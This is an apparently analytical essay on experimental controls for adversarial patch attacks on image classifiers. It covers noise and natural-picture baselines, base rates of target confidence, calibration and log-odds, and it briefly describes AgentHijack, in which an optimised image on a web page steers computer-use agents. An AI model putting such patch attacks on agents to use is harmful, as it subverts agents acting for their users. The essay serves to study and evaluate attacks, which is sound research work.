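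The unpatched baseline can't distinguish these two cases, because $C$ and $R_{\text{opt}}$ are the same in both. The low targeted success rate can't either. It means the patches didn't turn many images into cups and bananas, but an optimised texture could also disturb a classifier without steering it towards a particular class. Pintor and colleagues plot the accuracies under random patches but don't tabulate them or use them to split the loss for this group. The group lost less than its clean accuracy predicts, which would fit a loss caused mostly by the patch covering part of the image, but would also fit a weakened response to the optimised pattern.

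An experimenter who also tests a flat patch can divide the first bracket further, into $C - R_{\text{flat}}$ for covering and $R_{\text{flat}} - R_{\text{rand}}$ for the random texture. This split doesn't identify the cause of each error. Some images that fail under the flat patch would also have failed because of the optimised pattern alone. The formula attributes all of these failures to covering, so it can understate how many errors the optimised pattern could cause by itself.

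### Controls in two recent studies

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested patches against person detectors, which locate people in an image, so their results are not comparable with those for classifiers. In a laboratory, they displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away and from a range of angles. They repeated the test with the screen black and again with it showing random noise. Because the screen stayed in place, these controls covered the same part of the figure as the attack patches did.

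Their digital tests show how much the noise control can change the interpretation of a result. They scored detectors by average precision, a summary of how completely and how accurately a detector finds people, and set the score on unpatched images to 100. The table compares random noise with the optimised patch that worked best on YOLOv2, the detector they used for the optimisation:

| Detector | Random noise | Optimised patch | Share of the total loss that noise also caused |
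|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23 | 16.28 | 9% |
| YOLOv5x, not used in the optimisation | 88.40 | 77.83 | 52% |

On YOLOv2, the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the loss. On YOLOv5x, the same patch lowered the score by 22 points, but plain noise lowered it by more than half that amount. Without the noise control, a reader might attribute all 22 points to an attack that transfers between detectors.

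Noise is a less suitable control when the patch is far from the camera. Bagley and colleagues point out that a patch loses fine detail as it appears smaller in the image, because neighbouring colours blend together. Pixel noise therefore approaches a flat grey, while an optimised patch with larger blocks of colour keeps more of its pattern. The noise patch still matches the attack patch in area, but no longer in texture.

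*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to computer-use agents, AI systems that read screenshots and operate a computer. The attack patch is an image on a web page. For the main control, Liu and colleagues replace it with a harmless crop from a normal web screenshot and keep the page, patch size, position and rest of the test pipeline unchanged. Such a crop is closer to what the agent would normally see than a black rectangle or noise would be. They add random patches as a further control. They also put the optimised patch in the wrong position to test whether the attack depends on where the patch appears.

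### Untargeted and targeted claims

Controls without target content, such as blank, noise or unrelated patches, are well suited to untargeted claims because they test whether any object of the same size would also cause misclassification. *PatchAttack* (2020) reports attacks that search for the best patches separately for each image, and even plain grey rectangles brought the accuracy of the tested networks below 1 percent. An attacker who can choose the position therefore doesn't always need a pattern. If an untargeted attack includes a search for the best position, the control patch should go in the position that the search found, or have its own search.

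Targeted attacks are much harder with flat colours. In the same paper, the networks assigned at most 0.1 percent of images to the target class before any attack. Flat coloured patches raised this to only 26.53 percent, even though they covered 17 percent of the image on average and the attacker could adapt them to each image. Textured patches reached 99.7 percent or more on every network while covering less of the image.

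Nobody has searched for the best colour or position for a control patch, and nothing in it points to the target class, so on a classifier with 1,000 classes its targeted success rate will usually stay close to that of the unpatched images. Suppose an attack patch makes the classifier report "toaster" on 40 percent of photographs, and a noise patch does so on 0.1 percent. The difference of 39.9 points rules out covering part of the photograph and adding arbitrary texture as explanations, but few readers would have thought either explanation likely. A small photograph of a toaster, like the control that Brown and colleagues used, might also beat the noise patch by a wide margin without any optimisation.

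## How well does an ordinary picture of the target class work as a patch?

Comparing an attack patch with an ordinary picture of the target class tests whether the attack does more than add a small target object to the scene. A photograph of a dog with a picture of a toaster pasted into it shows both a dog and a toaster, so a classifier that can report only one class could reasonably report either. Using the ordinary picture as a patch measures how often the classifier reports the pasted object.

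The result depends heavily on size. Let $S_{\text{opt}}(a)$ be the targeted success rate of the optimised patch when it covers a share $a$ of the image, and $S_{\text{nat}}(a)$ the rate for the ordinary picture at the same size. The advantage of the optimised patch is

$$D(a) = S_{\text{opt}}(a) - S_{\text{nat}}(a)$$

When $a$ is tiny, neither patch has enough pixels to change many predictions, so $D$ is close to zero. When $a$ approaches 1, the ordinary picture of a toaster nearly fills the image and most classifiers will label it correctly, so even a perfect attack can do little better. $D$ can be large only at sizes in between, so a comparison at one badly chosen size could make a strong attack look useless.

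### A picture of a toaster as the control

Brown and colleagues measured success over a range of patch sizes for one target class, "toaster", with a picture of a toaster as the control. They tested three versions of the attack on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the first, they trained a single patch on all five networks together and averaged its success rate over them. In the second, they trained and tested a patch on one network. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has access to the network's internals. In the third, a black-box attack, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth.

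The results are plotted as curves of success rate against patch size, without a table. Each size was tested at random placements in 400 test images. The text describes the attacks as far more effective than inserting an image of the target class, and the real toaster's performance as "relatively poor", but gives no number for the toaster at any size. Karmon and colleagues read the white-box curves as showing that a patch had to cover about 10 percent of the image to succeed about 90 percent of the time.

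With 400 images, the standard error of a success rate is 2.5 percentage points at a rate of 50 percent and 1.5 points at 90 percent. Chance variation in the source images and positions is therefore too small to explain a wide gap between two curves. But the standard errors don't include variation between toaster pictures. A chrome toaster seen from the front might do much better than a white plastic one seen from above, and testing one picture on more images wouldn't reveal that difference.

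### How closely the control matches the attack

*Code from Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues, provides a notebook for repeating the experiment. The notebook comes with a few stand-in photographs instead of the ImageNet images because of licensing restrictions, but it documents the procedure in more detail than the paper does.

The notebook downloads one toaster picture and scores it with the same function as the attack patches. Both therefore go through the same random placement and the same random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees, and a trial succeeds only if "toaster" is the top prediction. The function tests 18 sizes, from 1 to 10 percent of the image in steps of one point and then up to 50 percent in steps of five. Because the patches are round, the diameter needed to cover a share $a$ of a square image, as a fraction of the image's width, is

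$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{a}{\pi}}$$

A patch covering 1 percent of a 299-pixel-wide image is about 34 pixels across, and one covering 10 percent is about 107. The toaster picture is a well-matched control because it has the same area, outline and range of positions as the attack patch.

The notebook's round mask cuts off the corners of the square toaster picture, about 21 percent of its area. If the toaster extends into the corners, this would make the control weaker than an uncropped picture. The scoring function also rounds success rates down to whole percentages, so with 400 images, a control recorded at 0 percent may have produced up to three toaster predictions.

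According to the notebook, the fifth network in the black-box test is also known: it is VGG19. The four training networks include VGG16, a shallower network of the same design, so this is a fairly easy transfer test. The toaster picture is a useful comparison here because it needs no access to any network. If a black-box patch did no better than the picture on an unfamiliar network, optimising the patch would give an attacker no advantage on that network.

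### Where the toaster picture is missing

In the paper's best-known result, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 percent confidence, but with the sticker beside the banana, it chose "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. Brown and colleagues don't report a test of the same scene with a printed picture of a toaster in place of the sticker. Their digital results suggest that the picture would have worked less well, but camera angle, lighting and printing could affect an ordinary picture and an optimised pattern differently.

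The missing comparison with an ordinary picture of a toaster matters more for the test on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app not used in training. The sticker had some effect on the app, but only when it took up a significant part of the image. An ordinary picture might have worked too at that size, so this result is weak evidence that the optimised pattern transferred to the app.

Size raises a similar problem for disguised patches. Brown and colleagues also trained patches to stay close to a tie-dye pattern, with a peace sign laid over them, and found that these were still largely effective. Karmon and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a disguised patch has to cover about 35 percent of the image to succeed as often as an undisguised one covering 10 percent. The fair control for the disguised patch is a toaster picture that also covers 35 percent, which the classifier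 should recognise more easily than a smaller one. The disguised patch can therefore have a smaller advantage over an ordinary picture than the undisguised patch does, even when both succeed 90 percent of the time.

### Is the patch more salient than a real toaster?

Brown and colleagues suggest a reason for the attack's advantage. A training photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient object. They believe the patch exploits this by being "much more salient" than real objects. They predict from this conjecture that a model that labels each object or region separately should label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image, but the paper doesn't test this.

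The toaster control fits the conjecture that the patch is unusually salient, since a picture of a real toaster makes the classifier predict "toaster" less often than a patch of the same size does. But the result fits other explanations equally well. The optimiser adjusts the patch to work at many sizes, whereas shrinking a photograph of a toaster may remove the details the network relies on. The photograph would then fail because it had become a poor picture of a toaster, and the patch could beat it without being unusually salient.

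Karmon and colleagues tried to test the conjecture with their own patches, which cover about 2 percent of the image. They started with a photograph of a killer whale that Inception v3 classified as a "baseball" because of a patch. They then changed pixels anywhere in the image, step by step, until the network classified it as a whale again, and added up the size of the changes at each pixel. If the network were responding only to the patch, most of the change should have been inside it. Many of the changes were, but many others strengthened features of the whale's body. When they pushed the image away from "baseball" without aiming for the whale, there was at least as much change outside the patch as inside. In two other examples, with the target classes "iPod" and "tree frog", most of the change was outside the patch.

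The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls the salience claim "invalidated", which is too strong. Karmon and colleagues examined much smaller patches than the ones Brown and colleagues needed for reliable success, and trained them with a different loss, which pushes the original class down as well as the target class up. The repairs show where a change to the image most easily reverses the prediction, which may not be where the error came from. Since the classes compete for probability, making the whale clearer can restore the correct prediction even if the patch alone caused the mistake. That objection applies less to the second test, which didn't target the whale class. The results count against a simple version of the conjecture in which the network ignores everything but the patch, but they don't settle why the larger patches work better than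 a toaster picture.

Another possibility is that the optimised patch is itself a kind of toaster picture. In a workshop version of their paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the patch sometimes resembles the target class. Karmon and colleagues noticed the same in their own patches, many of which contained fur, eyes or an overall shape typical of the target and looked somewhat like miniature versions of it. Such an attack may work by exaggerating the features that the network associates with toasters. Beating an ordinary picture would then show that optimisation made the depiction more effective, but not that the patch relies on features unrelated to toasters.

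### Some target classes are easier than others

Results from a control for "toaster" may not apply to other classes. Karmon and colleagues trained patches for 14 target classes and tested them on photographs of many source classes. On photographs of bananas, the baseball patch succeeded 98 percent of the time and a volcano patch of the same size succeeded 6 percent of the time. The source class also mattered, since the baseball patch succeeded only 18 percent of the time on photographs of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a large overall structure, such as volcanoes, are harder to fit into a small patch than classes with local structure, such as baseballs.

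Ordinary pictures probably also vary by class in how well they work as patches. A small baseball is still recognisable, and so is a piece of one with the stitching visible. Recognising a volcano depends more on seeing its outline and surroundings. A fair comparison across many target classes therefore needs natural patches from the same classes as the attacks, in the same proportions.

### Seven methods and two natural baselines

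Casper and colleagues compared attacks to ordinary pictures across randomly chosen target classes, in a paper first posted in 2021 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. The classifier was a ResNet50, and every patch covered one sixteenth of the image.

Their full method produces the patch with an image generator and adds three terms to the loss to disguise it. One term uses a discriminator, a network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones, to make the patch look realistic. The entropy term makes it look like one specific class, and the cross-entropy term makes it look unlike the target class. The other six methods leave out one or more of these parts:

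| Label in the paper | Image generator | Disguise terms in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Discriminator, entropy, cross-entropy |
| No Gen | No | Discriminator, entropy, cross-entropy |
| No Disc | Yes | Entropy, cross-entropy |
| No Ent | Yes | Discriminator, cross-entropy |
| No Patch X-ent | Yes | Discriminator, entropy |
| Only Gen | Yes | None |
| Brown et al. '17 | No | None |

For each method, they generated patches for random target classes until they had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if the ResNet50 didn't label it as the target class when the patch was the whole image. They then measured each patch's mean target confidence over 100 source images. The seven methods together gave 1,750 patches and 175,000 patch-image pairs.

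The confidences varied widely within every method, largely because the target classes were chosen at random. The method named after Brown and colleagues was the least effective at attacking the ResNet50. This doesn't show that the original toaster patch was weak, because the method differs from the 2017 attack. Casper and colleagues started every patch from a generated picture and penalised fine, high-contrast patterns in all seven methods. They also discarded every patch that the network recognised as the target class, and the original attack sometimes produces patches that resemble that class.

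Two natural baselines served as comparisons for the attacks. Resized pictures of the target class, used as patches, gave a mean target confidence of 0.0024. The other baseline, "randomly sampled patches from the center of target class images", gave 0.0018. The resized-picture baseline is at the bottom of the plot of the seven methods. Both values are so close to zero that they need careful interpretation.

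### A small toaster and a piece of a toaster

The "randomly sampled patches" are cropped from the middle of target-class images, where the object usually is. They aren't crops of arbitrary photographs, as the phrase might suggest. Both baselines therefore contain target content, but in different forms.

A square patch that covers one sixteenth of a 224-pixel-wide square image is 56 pixels wide. If a toaster is 160 pixels wide in a photograph of the same size as the image, resizing the photograph to fit the patch keeps the whole toaster visible but shrinks it to 40 pixels wide. A 56-pixel crop from the centre of the photograph keeps the toaster at its original scale but shows only about a third of its width.

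Resizing keeps the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts but loses fine texture. Cropping keeps the texture but loses the outline and surroundings, and if the object is off-centre, the crop may contain mostly background. A classifier that relies on texture might respond better to the crop, while one that relies on shape might respond better to the resized picture. Casper and colleagues don't say how large their crops were before pasting. If they cut larger crops and then shrank them, the second baseline lies somewhere between the two cases in this example.

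One of Casper and colleagues' attack patches had the target class "pufferfish", but viewed alone it looked like a crane, and the network classified it as one. They noticed that it also had the colouring and patterning of a pufferfish. They suggest that shrinking the patch may make these features more prominent and the finer crane-like ones less so, in which case the attack may exploit a bias related to size. Shrinking could also weaken a natural picture, because a photograph that the network labels correctly at full size may lose its decisive features when it covers one sixteenth of another image. Testing the natural patches at several sizes, as Brown and colleagues did with the toaster, would show how much of their weakness comes from shrinking.

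### Missing details about the natural baselines

For the attacks, Casper and colleagues report the number of patches, the number of source images and the distribution of results. For each natural baseline, they report only the kind of picture and the mean. A reader who wanted to repeat the measurement would also need to know:

- How many target-class pictures they used, from which classes, and on how many source images. The attack results depend strongly on the target class, so a different mix of classes could favour either side.
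- How much the results varied. One patched image with a target confidence of 0.6 among 1,000 others near zero would raise the mean by 0.0006, which is the whole difference between the two baselines.
- Whether they screened the pictures. The plot's caption calls the resized pictures "randomly sampled", which suggests that they didn't select the best ones. It doesn't say whether they first removed pictures that the ResNet50 already misclassified at full size.
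- The target confidence on the same source images without a patch.
- Whether they pasted the natural patches at random locations and with the same transformations as the attacks.

The description of the code that Casper and colleagues released doesn't fill these gaps. It lists one demonstration notebook for creating attacks and mentions no script for the baselines. It advises users to run several trials because the attacks vary in how well they work, which is another reason to want the spread of results for the natural patches.

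### Disguised attacks and undisguised pictures

The attack patches had to pass a disguise test that most of the natural patches would fail. The ResNet-50 that Kazoom and colleagues used labelled about 75 percent of unpatched ImageNet photographs correctly. If the network in this experiment was about as accurate, it would label roughly three quarters of ordinary target-class pictures as the target when given each one alone, and the test would have excluded those pictures.

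Casper and colleagues optimised the attack patches and selected ones that didn't look like the target class to the network, whereas the natural pictures show the target class openly and nobody optimised them. This makes the attacks' advantage more striking, because it can't come from the network simply recognising a patch as a picture of the target. The researchers selected patches for disguise rather than strength, so the 250 patches of each method include weak ones. The disguise test may also have removed some of the most effective patches, so the average attack might have been stronger without it.

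But comparing a disguised patch with a photograph of the target class doesn't show what the patch gains over an ordinary picture of the thing it appears to depict. For the patch that looks like a crane, testing this would require a photograph of a real crane as a control. If the crane photograph also raised the network's confidence in "pufferfish", part of the patch's success might come from an association the network already had.

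Casper and colleagues also tested the ResNet50 with patches optimised only on other networks, in an ensemble that included AlexNet, VGG19 and a vision transformer. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean target confidence above 0.1, clearly beating the natural baselines of 0.0024 and 0.0018 on the same kind of network. Casper and colleagues show only the best five of 64 patches of each type, so we don't know how many of the failed ones did no better than an ordinary picture.

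### The classifier matters too

These two papers compared attacks with ordinary pictures only on convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. A newer classifier might be better at recognising small objects, which would raise the natural patch's success rate and shrink the attack's advantage, even if the attack's own success rate stayed the same. A newer classifier could also be harder to attack but no better at recognising a small toaster. The success rate of a toaster picture on VGG16 or a ResNet50 is therefore not a reliable control for an attack on another model.

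## How should a target confidence near zero be read?

When Casper and colleagues used ordinary pictures of the target class as patches, the mean target confidence was 0.0024 for resized pictures and 0.0018 for centre crops. Both numbers are close to zero, but they are above 0.001, the average probability per class in a classifier with 1,000 classes, so either could reflect a real effect of the picture. To interpret them, a reader needs to know the target confidence without the picture.

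### The base rate with 1,000 classes

A 1,000-class classifier's softmax probabilities sum to one on every image, so their average is exactly 0.001. If an experimenter picks the target class uniformly at random, the expected target confidence is therefore 0.001, regardless of how good the classifier is or which photographs are used.

For one particular class, such as "toaster", the base rate could be higher or lower. Deriving it takes two assumptions: the set contains equally many photographs of each class, and the classifier's average toaster probability equals the share of photographs that show a toaster. The base rate for "toaster" is then 0.001 too. Let $m$ be the mean target confidence on photographs of the target class, and $r$ the mean on all the others. Then

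$$0.001 = 0.001\,m + 0.999\,r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \frac{1-m}{999}$$

If the toaster photographs average 0.75, $r$ is about 0.00025, and three quarters of the base rate comes from the one photograph in a thousand that shows a toaster. The formula also gives the expected target confidence when the experimenter picks the target at random from the 999 wrong classes for each photograph. In that case, the formula holds without either assumption, and $m$ is the mean confidence in the correct class.

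The target confidence of 0.0024 for resized pictures is 2.4 times the base rate over all photographs, but 9.6 times $r$, the rate over photographs that don't show the target class. For the centre crops, the multiples are 1.8 and 7.2. If $m$ were 0.9 instead of 0.75, $r$ would fall to 0.0001, and 0.0024 would be 24 times $r$.

The choice between these references depends on the source images. A random set of 100 ImageNet photographs has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one from the target class. One such photograph with a target confidence of 0.75 would raise the set's mean to about 0.008 without any patch, more than three times the 0.0024.

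Even without an unpatched figure, a mean target confidence of 0.0024 over many random target classes would have to come partly from the content of the pictures. If the pictures merely disturbed the classifier, for instance by covering part of the main object, the lost probability would go to other classes regardless of what the pictures showed. The target confidence averaged over all the wrong classes could then be at most 1/999, or about 0.001, even if the classifier lost all confidence in the correct class. But if Casper and colleagues used only a few target classes, unusually high base rates for those classes might also explain the excess, and without an unpatched figure a reader can't tell how much the pictures added.

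### Do average predictions match class frequencies?

The assumption about average predictions has a basis in how classifiers learn. The last layer of an ImageNet network usually adds a constant $b_k$, called a bias, to the logit of class $k$. The slope of the average cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to that constant is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(q_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\big)$$

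where $q_k(x_i)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ on training image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. At the minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so the average predicted probability equals the share of training images in the class. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, calls this the balance property and traces the result, for a broad family of regression models, to Nelder and Wedderburn. He writes about insurance, where the property makes the total of the predicted claims equal the total of the observed ones. Since the theorem concerns only the fitting procedure, it holds whatever process produced the data.

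However, the theorem covers only the data used for fitting, and only if the fitting reaches the minimum. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) calls it well known that stopping gradient-based training early biases networks, and rescales the predictions to correct for this. Test photographs can also differ from training photographs.

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports how often each of 50 networks predicted each class on a test set with 100 images per class. For the networks with no constraint on their capacity, the counts were mostly close to 100, but 32 classes were predicted clearly too often, such as "chimpanzee", or too rarely. These are counts of top predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about mean confidence.

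The assumption fails for some models. CLIP learns from pictures paired with text and can classify ImageNet photographs by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that CLIP's predictions on ImageNet strongly favour some classes. The average base rate over all classes is still 0.001 for CLIP, but the rate for "toaster" could be far from that.

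Even when the balance property holds, the rate on photographs without the target class depends on how difficult that class is. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on each ImageNet class. It ranged from 16 percent for "screen" to 100 percent for "ostrich", and averaged 93.1 percent for the easiest third of the classes and 59.4 percent for the hardest third. If mean confidence in the correct class equals accuracy in each group, the formula for $r$ gives 0.00007 for the easy classes and 0.0004 for the hard ones. A target confidence of 0.0024 would be about 35 times the first figure and 6 times the second. The higher rate for hard classes fits another of their findings, that models confuse more of the other classes with hard classes than with easy ones.

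### What calibration studies add

A classifier is fully calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies for every class and every value. Among photographs that receive a toaster probability of 0.3, for example, 30 percent should show toasters. Full calibration implies the balance property, because probabilities and frequencies that match at every value also match on average over all photographs. But a classifier can have the balance property without being fully calibrated. If a test set contained equally many toasters and bananas, a classifier that swapped the two labels with complete confidence would have the right average probability for both classes but be wrong about every one of those photographs.

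Most studies measure only the calibration of the top prediction, which is a weaker property. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, a measure called the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found substantial errors across several types of network. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found that some newer families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones.

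Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that even newer models tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of them correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8 percent correctly with an error of 0.038. Underconfidence leaves more probability for the other classes. If ConvNeXt were underconfident in every bin, its average top confidence would be about 0.77, and a random wrong class would receive at least 0.00023 on average. That is nearly as much as in the example with $m = 0.75$, although ConvNeXt mislabels only 14 percent of the photographs, so a more accurate classifier doesn't always have a lower base rate.

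We can learn little from these results about outputs near 0.001. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual calibration error covers only the top class, and that including all classes lets the huge number of tiny outputs dominate the score. For the paper's ImageNet network, the error was 0.0669 by the usual measure and 0.2237 when computed class by class. Grouping outputs into bins can also make calibration look better than it is. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports that, for a recalibrated VGG16 on ImageNet, the estimated error with 15 bins is about 0.02, when the true error is at least twice as large.

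*Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks* (2018) is unusual in looking at small probabilities directly. For its two models, predicted probabilities above 0.1 generally matched the observed frequencies. At very small values, the observed frequency seemed to level off while the predicted probability kept falling. The paper recommends checking calibration on a logarithmic scale, because high probabilities account for most of the error on an ordinary scale.

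The evidence supports 0.001 as a rough base rate for a classifier trained on ImageNet's balanced classes, but it doesn't establish the rate for a particular class and set of images. Running the classifier once on the unpatched source images would measure that rate.

### How many images could the pictures have affected?

A mean target confidence of 0.0024 could come from 0.0024 on every image, from 0.24 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest, or from complete confidence on 24 images in 10,000 and zero on the rest. A picture that gives the first pattern has almost no effect on any image. A picture that gives either of the others has a large effect on a few images, which might be useful to an attacker who could choose the scene.

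The mean does limit how common high confidence can be. Suppose a share $f$ of the insertions, each one a picture pasted into a source image, have a target confidence of at least $c$. They contribute at least $cf$ to the mean $\bar q$, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so

$$\bar q \ge cf \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f \le \frac{\bar q}{c}$$

Because the mean target confidence is 0.0024, at most 0.48 percent of insertions can reach 0.5. For the centre crops, the limit is 0.36 percent.

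The target class can be the top prediction with a confidence far below 0.5, so this doesn't limit the targeted success rate. With 1,000 classes, the top prediction needs a confidence only slightly above 0.001. Setting $c = 0.001$ gives a limit of 240 percent, which rules out nothing. If the classifier gave the target class 0.0024 on every image and split the rest evenly among the other 999 classes, the mean target confidence would be 0.0024 and the targeted success rate would be 100 percent.

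Classifiers seldom spread their probability so evenly across classes when given a photograph. If the experimenter found that every top prediction on the patched images had a confidence of at least 0.1, a mean target confidence of 0.0024 would limit the success rate to 2.4 percent. With a minimum of 0.2, the limit would be 1.2 percent. A high success rate is therefore very unlikely at this mean, but the experimenter can only learn the actual rate by counting how often the target class is the top prediction.

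### Does a mean above 0.5 guarantee success?

Casper and colleagues write in the caption to their plot of attack patches that the share of patches with a mean target confidence above 0.5 gives a lower bound for the top-1 success rate. The argument works for a single image, where a confidence above 0.5 makes the target the top-1 class, but a mean above 0.5 across images guarantees much less.

Let $s$ be the targeted success rate of one patch and $\bar q$ its mean target confidence. The target confidence is at most 1 on images where the patch succeeds. Where it fails, some other class has at least as much probability as the target, so the target confidence is at most 0.5. Therefore

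$$\bar q \le s + 0.5\,(1 - s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \ge 2\bar q - 1$$

A mean target confidence of 0.51 guarantees only that the success rate is at least 2 percent. For example, a patch could give the target class 1.00 on four photographs and 0.49 on the other 96, where another class gets 0.51. Its mean would be 0.5104 and its success rate 4 percent. If all 250 patches of one method behaved like this, every patch would have a mean above 0.5, but the method's success rate would be 4 percent.

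The bound can also fail with more realistic numbers. Nixon and colleagues note that networks typically make very confident predictions, so suppose every target confidence is either 0 or 1. Each patch's mean confidence then equals its success rate. If 60 of 100 patches have a mean of 0.6 and the other 40 have a mean of zero, the share of patches with a mean above 0.5 is 60 percent, but the success rate over all patches and images is 36 percent.

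The caption is correct under one reading, in which "attack success rate" means the share of patches whose target class has the highest average confidence. Few readers would understand the term this way. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the 100 source images gives 1,000 class averages that still sum to one, so a class with an average above 0.5 has the highest average. The share of patches above 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on the success rate in this sense.

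The plotted means give a lower bound on the success rate. A patch with a mean target confidence of $\bar q$ must succeed on at least a fraction $2\bar q - 1$ of its images, which is 80 percent for a mean of 0.9 and half for a mean of 0.75. Averaging these bounds over a method's patches, with zero in place of any negative value, gives a lower bound for the method. But counting the top predictions directly over each method's 25,000 pairs of patches and images would have been simpler and more informative.

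### Difference, ratio and log-odds

An experimenter can compare an attack with a baseline by subtracting one confidence from the other or by dividing one by the other. A third option is to compare their log-odds. The log-odds of a confidence $q$ are

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is zero at 0.5 and falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The table compares an attack with a mean target confidence of 0.5 to four possible baselines:

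| Baseline confidence | Log-odds of the baseline | Attack minus baseline | Attack divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 (resized pictures) | −6.03 | 0.4976 | 208 |
| 0.0018 (centre crops) | −6.32 | 0.4982 | 278 |
| 0.001 (base rate, all images) | −6.91 | 0.4990 | 500 |
| 0.00025 (base rate, images without the target class) | −8.29 | 0.4998 | 2,000 |

The attack is the same in every row and the difference hardly changes, but the ratio grows almost tenfold from the first row to the last. Someone who wanted the attack to look strong could report that it raised the target confidence 2,000-fold, while someone else could describe it as 208 times better than an ordinary picture.

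Ratios to a tiny baseline also make weak attacks look strong. A patch that raises the target confidence from 0.00025 to 0.05 multiplies it by 200, but the classifier still gives 95 percent of its probability to other classes. A patch that raises it from 0.25 to 0.75 only triples it, yet probably changes many more predictions. The ratio is also unstable. If the baseline averages 0.0024 over 100 photographs and nearly all of that comes from one photograph with a target confidence of 0.24, leaving that photograph out could multiply the ratio many times over.

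Log-odds make small confidences easier to compare. The resized pictures are 0.29 above the centre crops on this scale, the same distance as from a confidence of 0.50 to one of 0.57. They are also 0.88 above the base rate of 0.001. The scale has a direct meaning inside the classifier, because the log-odds of the target class equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits:

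$$\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = z_t - \ln\sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j}$$

If a picture raises the target's logit by 4 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the target's log-odds rise by 4 whatever the starting confidence. The confidence itself might rise by 0.002 or by 0.7, depending on where it started.

However, the result depends on whether the experimenter averages the confidences before or after converting them to log-odds. If the target confidence is 0.0024 on every image, both orders give −6.03. If it is 0.24 on one image in a hundred and 0.00001 on the others, the log-odds of the mean are still −6.03, but the mean of the log-odds is −11.4. The mean of the log-odds depends mostly on outputs so small that their exact size has no practical importance, and calibration studies give little reason to trust them.

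Recalibration can change small confidences too. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, which never changes the top prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" 0.90 and "toaster" 0.0024, a ratio of 375 to 1. Dividing the logits by 1.5 reduces the ratio to 52 to 1. Both conditions therefore need the same temperature. A comparison of confidences between two classifiers also partly reflects how each developer set the scale of the logits.

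The difference in confidence is the better main measure because it shows how much of the classifier's probability the attack captures. Log-odds are a useful supplement when an experimenter wants to know whether a control had any effect at all. In that case it is best to save the logits themselves. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) notes that the softmax saturates for very confident predictions when computers store numbers with limited precision.

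### Why might an ordinary picture score near zero?

A low score for a picture of the target class has at least four possible explanations. The object may be too small for the classifier to recognise. The classifier may recognise it but give nearly all the probability to the main object in the photograph. A crop may have missed the object. Or the code may contain a mistake.

The second explanation is easy to underestimate. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives "dog" a logit of 10 and each of the other 999 classes a logit of 0. The toaster confidence is then about 0.00004. Now suppose that pasting in a picture of a toaster raises the toaster logit to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The toaster confidence rises to 0.0024, the same as the mean for the resized pictures, and "toaster" now ranks second out of 1,000 classes, although "dog" still has a confidence of 0.95. On a plain background that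 gave every other class a logit of 0, the same picture would make "toaster" the top prediction, with a confidence of about 0.05.

ImageNet's labels probably encourage this dominance. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), about 29 percent of the photographs it relabelled contain several objects or an object with several equivalent labels, but each photograph has only one official label. A classifier gets a low training loss on such photographs by predicting which object the label refers to. The paper argues that much of the progress on ImageNet came from classifiers exploiting biases in the labelling. If a photograph showed a large dog with a small toaster in the corner, the label would most likely be "dog", so a classifier might give "toaster" very little probability even if its features clearly represented the toaster.

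Each explanation suggests a different check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The object is too small | Paste the picture at 1/16 of the image, then 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and finally show it at full size | The confidence is near zero at 1/16 and high at full size |
| The main object dominates | Record the rank of the target class, and paste the picture at its original small size onto a plain grey image | The target ranks near the top behind the main object, and becomes the top prediction on grey |
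| The crop misses the object | Look at the crops, and enlarge each one to fill the image | The classifier recognises the whole picture but not the enlarged crop |
| The code is faulty | Send the picture through the pasting code with the patch covering the whole image | The confidence is near zero, although the classifier recognises the same file without the pasting code |

The full-size check should come first. If the classifier doesn't recognise the picture when it fills the image, either the picture is a poor example of its class or the code has a bug, and testing smaller sizes can't reveal anything more.

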